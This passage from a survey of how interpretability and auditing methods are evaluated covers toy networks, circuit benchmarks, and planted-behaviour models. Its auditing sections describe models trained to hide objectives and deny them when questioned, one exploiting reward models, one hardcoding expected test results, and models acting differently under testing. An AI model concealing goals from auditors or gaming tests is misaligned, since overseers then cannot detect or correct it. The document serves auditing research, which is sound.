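Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set into a third. Another is shuffling five cards, which can be done in 120 ways. One shuffle followed by another always has the same effect as a single shuffle. The disputed explanations of small networks that Barez and colleagues describe concern this kind of task.

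Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine two shuffles into one. In the general algorithm they proposed, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and scores every possible answer by comparing its matrix with the product. The right answer scores highest. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm reduces to the Clock.

Several families of matrices can represent the same group, so the choice of matrices isn't fixed. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two families. One consists of single numbers that indicate only whether a shuffle is even or odd, and the other consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Together, they accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. A reader might easily have concluded that small networks combine shuffles this way.

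Chughtai and colleagues then trained the same network 50 times, changing only the random starting point. That pair of families was the most common result, but some networks used others, including families of larger matrices, and some used more than two. Networks trained on six other groups also varied. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the general algorithm was universal but the specific features and circuits were not, and that studying one network isn't enough to understand how networks in general do a task.

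Their general algorithm was also challenged. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) studied networks trained on the same group and explained them in terms of cosets, equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided. It warns that more than one theory can fit the same observations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both earlier accounts describe the weights of individual neurons correctly but don't describe precisely how the neurons combine. It offered a new explanation and tested it by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network in less time than trying every input would take. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.2 for brute force, but the new explanation didn't hold in some of the 100 networks tested.

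In toy models, researchers can largely remove selection due to random starting points by training more networks, since each one takes little compute. Retraining a large language model 50 times is infeasible. Studies of such models usually describe a model from a single training run, and how much the mechanism would vary between runs remains unknown.

### Arithmetic in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a different kind of mechanism from the one in the toy networks. An interpretability method that found the Clock in a small network might therefore not find it in a large one.

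In Llama-3 8B, a few attention heads first copy information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the final position. Neurons in the later MLP blocks then respond to simple patterns. One neuron, for example, is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Others respond to only one of the numbers, for instance when the first is even, and often pass information on to later layers instead of raising an answer's score directly. The model can answer 158 without any single neuron identifying that number, because many neurons each raise its score a little.

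Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the most important neurons to a type of heuristic. When they disabled the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts to which that heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, as one would expect if several heuristics support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, whose training history is public, the heuristics already explained most of the model's arithmetic when it first became able to do arithmetic well, so they did not replace a tidier mechanism late in training.

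A model that adds with many overlapping heuristics might not have a carry variable, which may explain why Mueller and colleagues had so little success finding one.

The contrast with the toy networks is less clear than it looks, because they learned modular addition, while a language model learns ordinary subtraction alongside thousands of other things. Some of the trigonometry seems to carry over. Nikankin and colleagues accept earlier evidence that language models use wave-like features of numbers, but consider this only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark later argued in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that language models do use trigonometry.

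Nikankin and colleagues also restricted what they studied. To find the circuit, they used only prompts that the model completed correctly and in which every number was a single token. They note that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently, since the methods people learn at school depend on separate digits. They defined the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people can recognise, and the neurons they couldn't classify showed no clear pattern. So even in this messier case, the 91% describes the neurons behind correct answers to short problems.

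### Simplified stand-ins on unfamiliar data

Researchers can also simplify an existing model instead of training a simple one. A common approach is to compress part of the model's activations to a few dimensions, study those, and assume they contain what matters. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption by running the simplified model in place of the original.

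One study trained small transformers to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets of 20 kinds, then compressed the numbers that determine where an attention head attends. With these numbers reduced to four dimensions, the compressed model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed model often disagreed with it. The compressed model had kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, which was enough for familiar patterns.

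A stand-in can also lead researchers to expect too much of the real model. In another stand-in, the attention head attended only to the token with the highest relevance score, instead of spreading its attention across several. This version did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on larger, though still small, models trained on Java code. The compressed stand-ins matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, but deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. Agreement outside Java dropped most for predictions that require exact copying, such as repeating a name used earlier in the code. With one attention head compressed, the stand-in agreed with the original on 75% of these predictions in Java and on as few as 61% in a language the model wasn't trained on. Building the stand-in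 from more varied data might narrow these gaps, but it might not help if the original relies on an important but weak feature, because compression tends to discard weak features.

### Comparing constructed circuits with natural ones

More recent work allows a numerical comparison between constructed and trained networks. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the better of two circuits of the same size gets the higher faithfulness score. The better circuit is the one that gives the full model's answers more often on new prompts or, for one task that involves comparing years, the one that gives valid answers more often.

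They ran four circuit-finding methods on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks that small language models had learned in ordinary training, including the Mary-and-John task. The table shows how often the worse of two circuits from the same method had the better faithfulness score.

| Replacement for activations outside the circuit | InterpBench networks | Ordinarily trained models |
|---|---|---|
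| Activations from other prompts | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average activations | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

When the replacement activations came from other prompts, someone who had tested the score only on InterpBench would therefore have expected about half as many wrong choices as it made on ordinarily trained models. However, the two sets of models differ in their tasks and architectures as well as in how the mechanism arose. One of the four methods showed the opposite pattern, with more wrong choices on InterpBench. Most mistakes were also small with activations from other prompts. For every method, the wrongly preferred circuits were on average less than two percentage points worse on the ordinarily trained models and less than half a point worse on InterpBench.

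The quality of the circuits varied more. A refined form of edge attribution patching found circuits that matched the model's answers at least 99.7% of the time on average in each of the ten InterpBench networks. It did almost as well on the Mary-and-John task and on comparing years, but averaged 83% on acronyms and 34.5% on completing Python documentation. The published circuits for the last two tasks scored 88% and 34%. Every circuit had to be the same size as the published one, so the low scores may reflect that limit more than a failure of the method.

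Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong choices to "context distortion". When an experimenter replaces the activations outside a circuit, the components inside it receive combinations of inputs that they would never normally get. A circuit can then score well because it works well on these unusual inputs. To test this, they took 100 wrong choices that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original activations around both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a partial restoration that made the better circuit score better than the other, again on new prompts. This is good evidence that context can cause the error, though restored activations may also supply information that a circuit would not compute by itself. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement with a model's answers does not prove that a circuit uses the model's mechanism.

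A second comparison concerns AI agents that explain circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 84 InterpBench circuits and asked it to describe what each component does. They left out the Mary-and-John circuits in case the agent remembered them. They then tried the agent on a circuit that Llama-3 8B learned in ordinary training and uses to add three numbers. The table gives the average score for the descriptions, with 1 for a correct description and 0.5 for a partly correct one.

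| Model running the agent | 163 components in InterpBench | 10 components in Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.20 |

Gemini did slightly better than the other two models on the constructed circuits but far worse on the natural one, where it described only one component correctly. The other two scored higher on the natural circuit than on the constructed ones. Part of their improvement may come from a difference in scoring, because Khan and colleagues used the lower of two AI judges' scores for InterpBench and a majority vote of three people for Llama. That difference can't explain why Gemini's score fell. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the results do show that a good score on InterpBench doesn't guarantee a good score elsewhere.

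The Llama circuit includes attention heads that look important through the logit lens but make little difference when an experimenter intervenes on them. Khan and colleagues kept these heads in deliberately, and Gemini failed because it often treated them as causes of the answer. In InterpBench, every component that the agent has to explain belongs to the mechanism by design, so assuming that every component matters does not hurt an agent's performance.

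## Does the way a behaviour is planted decide whether a method can find it?

Toy models and InterpBench networks carry out short, simple computations. They don't show the behaviours an auditor might want to find in a commercial model, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests. To test methods on such behaviours, researchers plant them in an ordinary language model. The planted behaviour serves as the ground truth, but researchers don't know the mechanism that produces it.

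Whoever plants the behaviour also chooses how to plant it. If the planting process leaves traces that natural behaviours lack, a method may score well by detecting those traces, and its score will be little evidence of how well it would detect a natural behaviour.

### How researchers plant a behaviour

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data. Papers often call the result a "model organism". For example, researchers who want a model to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turns to war can train it on demonstrations. They write conversations in which an assistant does this and train the model to produce the assistant's words.

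They can also train the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles or test reports that another language model has written. The documents mention the habit or describe the model as having it. The model learns to predict this text the same way it learned to predict web pages, and then tends to behave as the documents describe.

A third way is to use preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt and two answers, for example one that mentions submarines and one that doesn't. The usual training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

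−log σ(β × [*g*(preferred) − *g*(rejected)])

Here *g* is how much the log-probability of an answer has risen since training began, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when *g* for the preferred answer rises relative to *g* for the rejected one. If the two answers differ only in the submarines, the model can learn little else from the pair. A model trained on demonstrations, however, also learns the tone, length and layout of the answers it imitates.

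### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had acquired it, and three found the objective. People can play only once with each model, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have since replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed.

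The game measures a method by its uplift, which is the investigator's success rate with the method minus the rate without it. A method that reveals something true can still have no uplift if a few ordinary questions would have revealed it too.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for games of this kind, all from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They made one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession. The behaviours included constant flattery, invented citations on AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and in others with 40,000 synthetic documents. Many of the models readily admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder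 training had the models imitate answers from which another model had removed the confession. The stricter training also penalised confessions.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses and succeeded if a language model judged any of them to be right, which is a lenient rule. It ran 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

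With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which did not use the target's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write the openings of many texts, let the target continue them, and showed the agent the results.

Five tools used the target model's internals: SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations as it generates text. The average uplift from these tools depended on both stages of training.

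| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average uplift of the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Less than 1 point either way |
| Synthetic documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

Someone who had tested only document-trained models with the milder training would have concluded that tools for looking inside the model help. With the stricter training, the same tools on average distracted the agent from questions that would have worked. The targets also differed in overall difficulty. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for document-trained models with the milder training and 22.2% for demonstration-trained models with the stricter training.

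Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all of which had the milder training against confession. This may explain part of the pattern, since the tools may suit that kind of target. The most striking success they describe for SAEs involves one of those 12, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this scepticism in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs and 1 of 16 without.

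A low score can also result from how the investigator agent uses the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE tool gave the agent a useful clue by returning features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The uplift therefore measures how well a particular agent can use a tool, and a better agent might find more with the same SAE.

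### Why fine-tuning can leave an obvious trace

One explanation for the easier targets is that fine-tuning on a single topic changes a model's activations even when the topic is irrelevant. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this by running random web text through a fine-tuned model and through the original it came from. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated

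*δ* = average of [*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)]

where *h* is the activations at a middle layer and the average is over 10,000 texts. If fine-tuning had changed the model only where the planted behaviour was relevant, *δ* should contain almost nothing about that behaviour.

*δ* contained a great deal of information about the fine-tuning. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, a method related to the logit lens converted *δ* into words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added a scaled-up *δ* to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model recommended high-growth stocks.

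They repeated the analysis on 33 models with planted behaviours, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of these had learned false facts from synthetic documents. An agent built on GPT-5 received the results for each model, could ask up to five questions, and identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the results identified it in 39% of cases, even though it could ask 50 questions. This was a lenient standard, since naming the topic was enough for the false-fact models. The agent with the results gave a fairly detailed description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

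Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about baking cakes, a model can predict the examples slightly better by representing baking regardless of the input. The fine-tuning data has no examples about anything else, so training doesn't penalise this.

To test this, they removed the trace and measured how well the model then predicted text. At every token they replaced *h*(fine-tuned) with

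*P* *h*(original) + (1 − *P*) *h*(fine-tuned), where *P* = *δδ*ᵀ / ‖*δ*‖²

*P* picks out the part of the activations along *δ*, so the model kept everything else it had learned. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, as one would expect if the trace helps predict that data. On unrelated text, predictions improved in two of the three. The exception was a small Gemma model, in which replacing activations along almost any direction did some damage.

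This account also gives a reason to doubt that such models are realistic. A natural behaviour usually comes from training on a broad mixture of data, where a constant bias towards cakes would make most predictions worse. The researchers checked models fine-tuned for general chat and found little or no readable trace. Models fine-tuned on a specialised domain had a trace, but a weaker one than the planted-behaviour models. The researchers also compared some planted-behaviour models with versions from before chat training, so that *δ* included the effects of chat training. The agent identified the planted facts about as well as before, so training on documents about one topic had left a clearer trace than all of chat training.

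Researchers have proposed mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding 4,000 ordinary passages to 40,000 synthetic documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent scored above the grade for naming the topic. However, one of the three models also learned the false facts less well.

### One behaviour, seven ways to plant it

A weaker behaviour may be harder to find regardless of how researchers plant it, and AuditBench did not equalise how often its models showed their behaviours. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) equalised this rate for 61 models built from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with about a billion parameters each. They planted three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines. Asked when the battleship Bismarck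 was launched, a model with the submarine habit gives a date and adds that U-boats were intensifying their blockade at the time.

The researchers planted each behaviour in seven ways. Six modify a finished model with demonstrations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh adds the behaviour during ordinary training. Because OLMo's training data is public, the researchers could take the stage in which the model learns from about 378,000 preference pairs, rewrite or add less than 2.5% of the pairs, and rerun the whole stage. Combining three behaviours, seven methods and two base models gives 42 of the 61 models. The rest repeat some of these combinations with the data in a different order or from a different source.

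The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all versions of a given behaviour appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. The rates were about 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines (an unmodified OLMo already mentions submarines in 21% of answers on military topics). On irrelevant prompts, the behaviours appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. An investigator that read only ordinary answers to irrelevant prompts could almost never tell what the behaviour was, except in the OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents. The researchers left document-trained submarine models out of their main results.

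They then tried activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences in format between layers. In the main results, they applied each method to the difference between the model with the planted behaviour and an earlier version of it. An investigator that hadn't been told the behaviour had to name it from the output of the oracles or of steering. For the two lenses, a judge that had been told the behaviour picked out the relevant words, and the score was their total probability.

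The differences were large. The table shows the logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models at the highest-scoring of three layers.

| How the submarine habit was planted | Share of military answers with submarines | Logit lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs woven into ordinary training | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs afterwards, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs afterwards, alone | 74.9% | 0.208 |
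| Demonstrations afterwards, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Demonstrations afterwards, alone | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest score is about 20 times the lowest, although the model with the lowest score mentions submarines slightly more often. A researcher who happened to use demonstrations would have thought much better of the logit lens than one who altered the original training data.

Weaving the behaviour into ordinary training also made it harder to find with activation oracles. The investigator named the behaviour correctly in 10.8% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models. With both the oracles and steering, the woven-in version scored essentially lowest or second-lowest for every behaviour in both base models. With the logit lens, the woven-in OLMo model scored highest of the seven for Italian food, but all the scores for that behaviour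 were low and many were no better than noise.

Szablewski and colleagues also found a less demanding way to make the behaviour hard to find. They had each planted-behaviour model (the teacher) answer a set of prompts, then trained a fresh copy of the other base model (the student) on those answers, a procedure called distillation. The students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles revealed it in only 16.3% of attempts, against 41.1% for the directly trained models. When the teacher had learned from preference pairs, the figure for its students was 5.6%.

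Every student learned from demonstrations, as did the most readable submarine model in the table. So how easy a behaviour is to find depends on the source of the demonstrations as well as the training method. The researchers suggest that the original fine-tuning data had an unnatural style, which the students never saw because their teachers answered in a more ordinary way. This explanation is plausible but untested. Distillation doesn't always hide a behaviour. Oracles did well on students whose teacher was an unmodified model following written instructions, although some of these students also revealed the behaviour in ordinary answers.

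The source of the data also mattered in a more direct comparison. The researchers replaced the submarine data they had adapted from existing datasets with examples a language model wrote from scratch. The new models mentioned submarines about as often, but the behaviour was consistently harder to find. The researchers tested the order of the examples only on the cake facts, where it made little difference. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which way of planting a behaviour made it easiest to detect.

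### The disagreement about unrelated data

If overfitting to one topic causes the trace, mixing in other topics should weaken it. In eight comparisons between OLMo models in the Lottery study, adding unrelated data substantially lowered the success of activation oracles in two, raised it in two, and left it about the same in four. The logit lens results tended to support the earlier finding, as the submarine table shows, but many of the others were too close to noise to count as evidence.

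Matching behaviour rates may explain some of the conflict. Minder and colleagues kept the number of synthetic documents fixed and added ordinary text, so the planted beliefs could weaken along with the trace. In the Lottery study, the mixed models trained until they showed the behaviour as often as the others. The OLMo cake model trained on preference pairs needed 2,688 examples without mixing and 13,504 with it. Half of the 13,504 were about cakes, so the mixed model saw about two and a half times as many cake examples. This may have restored some of the trace that mixing had removed.

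This can't be the whole explanation, because in two of the three models that Minder and colleagues tested, the trace faded much more than the false beliefs did. Minder and colleagues also used 40,000 synthetic documents per model, whereas no document-trained model in the Lottery study saw more than 1,440 examples. About 36% of the unrelated training data for the Lottery study's demonstration and preference-pair models were duplicates, which further complicates the comparison. For now, benchmark designers cannot assume that a planted behaviour is a hard test just because its training data were diverse.

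### The advantage of having the original model

Most of these results depend on comparing two models, which a real auditor may be unable to do. The developer of a new commercial model may have earlier versions of it, but none that differs only in the behaviour the auditor is looking for, and an outsider may have no earlier version at all. In the Lottery study, the logit lens score of 0.687 for the submarine model trained on demonstrations came from the difference between two models. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the submarine model alone, the highest score at any of the three layers was about 0.0002.

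SAEs did poorly even with a reference model. The researchers applied existing SAEs to 12 of the Gemma models and counted how many of the most affected features were related to the planted behaviour. Only one model scored above the noise, and only slightly. The test used one set of SAEs at one layer, so it is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

### Does a more realistic model hide its behaviour better?

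The studies so far suggest that planted behaviours are too easy to find and that more realistic planting would make them harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, show that this isn't always so. They argue that a planted-behaviour model should meet three conditions before anyone uses it to test a method:

- It shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and not when the trigger is absent.
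- It keeps the abilities of the original model, which they measure with a test of general knowledge (MMLU) and a rating of its conversation (MT-Bench).
- Its output looks natural. A judge shouldn't be able to tell its reasoning on school mathematics problems from the original model's, and activation differences on unrelated text shouldn't reveal the behaviour.

They applied these criteria to Pando, an older set of planted-behaviour models, and to 19 of the OLMo models from the Lottery study. Some of the 19 were noticeably damaged. The original OLMo scored 5.34 out of 10 for conversation, while the cake model trained on demonstrations with unrelated data scored 3.85. The cake models trained on documents kept their conversational ability, but 22.5% of the words decoded from their activation differences were related to the planted beliefs. With unrelated data mixed in, the figure was 25.2%.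 This measurement closely follows the method of Minder and colleagues, so differences in how the two groups measured the trace don't fully explain their disagreement about mixing.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the tests with activation oracles and the logit lens. When they applied the logit lens to the planted-behaviour model alone, it did better on models that had stayed closer to the original. After they removed the average differences between the three behaviours, its score had a rank correlation of +0.76 with general knowledge, +0.61 with conversation and +0.58 with natural reasoning. (A rank correlation of +1 means that two measures rank the models in the same order.) If closeness to the original is a sign of realism, the more realistic models were easier to read with the logit lens.

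The finding is narrower than the correlation of +0.76 suggests. Activation oracle scores had no clear relationship with any of the criteria, and neither did logit lens scores when the lens was applied to differences between models. Most of the pattern comes from the training method, because models trained on preference pairs kept more of their abilities and had higher logit lens scores than models trained on demonstrations or documents. With only 19 models, it is hard to separate the effect of staying close to the original model from other effects of preference training.

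The scores were also tiny. In the submarine models, relevant words received a total probability of about 0.0009 in the best case and 0.0002 in the worst. These words included "ships" and "defenders", which appeared in all five models and might well appear in a model with no planted behaviour. They came from a middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues had found that scores without a reference model did not rise above the noise. The judge knew what to look for, and an investigator who didn't might not have seen the words as significant. The correlation is therefore much better evidence against a simple rule that realism hides behaviour than for a rule that realism makes it easier to find.

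The Lottery models limit what both analyses can show. With a billion parameters, they are probably too small for sophisticated deception, and they would have no need to conceal a preference for submarines. The woven-in version also changes only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours introduced earlier to be harder to find, because later training would mix them more thoroughly with everything else the model learns, but they did not test this.

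Wang and colleagues planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, and low doses for Asian patients. They kept 163 models that reliably showed a bias and had an AI agent audit each one. Among the models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of +0.49). Among the models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that conversed better (−0.40).

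These experiments also gave a reason not to add unrelated conversations. In all six comparisons, mixing them in made the models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's, partly because the models picked up the style of the added data. With one dataset, 11.1% of the mixed models' written reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% of the original model's. Mixing also had little benefit, because the activation differences of the unmixed models already revealed almost nothing about the biases. A change that makes a model more realistic by one measure can therefore make it less realistic by another.

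Testing only on the hardest planted cases, on the assumption that natural behaviours will be no harder, may not solve the problem, because the hardest case for activation oracles may be an easier one for the logit lens. The order can also change with the behaviour and the base model. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their ways of training best matches the difficulty of auditing future models. Until somebody does, a method's average score over planted-behaviour models depends on how many of each kind the benchmark happens to include.

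## How do methods perform on cases that were not chosen for convenience?

Researchers can find out whether planted behaviours are a fair test by trying the same tools on natural ones, but natural behaviours come with no ground truth to check an explanation against. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) checks predictions instead. If a tool reveals why a model did something, it should help an investigator predict which changes to the prompt would stop the model from doing it. The experimenters can then make the change, run the model again and see whether the prediction was right.

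### Natural behaviours in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues built an automated pipeline called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The rest come from datasets in which the model has special instructions or software tools.
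2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads all the answers to a prompt and rates how unexpected the behaviour in them is, from 1 to 5. A behaviour goes forward if it scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30% of the answers.
3. An agent looks for the cause. It edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs, usually for 10 to 15 different edits.
4. A judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation. Only well-supported investigations remain.

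One prompt contained an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down, and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. When asked to explain the script, Google's Gemma 3 27B said that the function returns numbers from 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. The agent suspected that the parameter names were misleading the model, since "max" sounds like an upper limit. It renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. The model then misstated the range in 1 of 30 answers.

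Other names gave results in between.

| Names of the two parameters | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

The agent also tested other explanations. When it removed the rest of the script, the error rate was 93%, so the surrounding code did not cause the mistake. When it added a comment explaining what each parameter really does, the rate fell only to 73%. These experiments are strong evidence that the pair of names causes the mistake, and they did not require looking inside the model.

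Karvonen and colleagues then turned such experiments into a test for interpretability tools. Each question includes a behaviour, an edit, and the claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the cases in between. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits the agent chose to try.

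The investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and the claim and gave a probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also call one tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, an SAE with a written label for each feature, and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a model trained to describe an activation in free text. The table shows scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the investigator gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

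| Investigator | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved performance, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Varying the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call did not help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. The result was the same on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, whether it answered directly or reasoned in writing first.

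### Why the tools did not help

The investigator did take the tools into account. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

One of the losses came from a conversation about Twitch, a streaming site. A user asked what goals streamers set for themselves, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool, and changing the default removed the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers. The investigator concluded that Gemma used the name because xqc is famous and that the default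 didn't matter. Without the NLA, the investigator had got the case right because it noticed where the name appeared.

In one of the successes, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The investigator had to predict whether Gemma would stop recommending it if the prompt added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's output contained no sign that Gemma was distinguishing models that generate text from models that don't. The investigator correctly inferred from this that the reminder would make no difference.

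The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. In a closer analysis of 479 true claims, the NLA's output stated that one caused the other for only three.

Karvonen and colleagues' explanation starts from the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves, which let an investigator succeed by looking for topics that don't belong in the conversation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) had reported an extreme example in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Features representing those biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, whatever the topic. The cause of a natural behaviour, by contrast, is often a detail of the prompt, like the names "max" and "min". An investigator who has read the prompt learns little from a tool that reports those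 names.

This is plausible, but the two settings differ in the task as well as in whether the behaviour was planted. In an auditing game, the investigator has to discover the behaviour. In CHIVE, it already knows the behaviour and has to judge what would change it. A tool could be good at the first task and useless for the second, even on the same model. Running the CHIVE task on models with planted behaviours would help separate the two explanations. The contrast is also less sharp than it sounds, because in AuditBench the tools that read or changed the target's internals gave a clear average uplift in only one of the four kinds of planted-behaviour model.

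Karvonen and colleagues doubt that these tools are most useful for discovering hypotheses. They took four published cases in which an NLA had pointed researchers to the cause of an odd behaviour, such as a model replying in Russian to an English prompt. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for each case and model. However, they knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess, and they tested only four cases.

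The lack of uplift could have other explanations. The activations may not contain the causal relationship, in which case finding it would require tracing circuits or examining weights. Or the activations may contain it, but current tools fail to detect it.

### What CHIVE leaves out

The investigator could read the model's activations but not change them. This restriction was hard to avoid, because an investigator that could change the prompt or the activations could more or less get the answer by running the experiment. But the restriction excludes steering and activation patching, so the result is no evidence about the methods most circuit research depends on.

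It is also unclear how much any tool could have improved on predictions made from the conversation alone, though there was at least a little room for improvement. After training on the outcomes of thousands of earlier experiments, Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour better than Opus did from the conversation alone, by 0.015 on the same scale. A much larger Qwen model beat Opus by 0.033. These figures come from the full set of claims, before filtering.

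To build CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues removed claims whose cause was vague, claims that failed when another agent tried the same edit, and edits that changed more than one thing. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims. They wanted to exclude cases such as a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after any small change in wording. Clear causes are easier to explain, so the filters could have favoured the tools, or they could have made the conversation alone so informative that the tools had nothing to add. The researchers therefore repeated the test on all 4,433 claims. Scores dropped by a few points, and the tools still gave no uplift.

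The unfiltered claims are also a selected sample of model behaviour. Each comes from a behaviour that Opus flagged as surprising, under instructions that the researchers had revised many times to get interesting cases. The behaviour had to be fairly common, and an agent had to find good evidence of its cause by editing the prompt, which excludes behaviour that no clean edit can explain. Karvonen and colleagues' example of a harder case is a model that acts differently because it has detected, without saying so, that someone is testing it.

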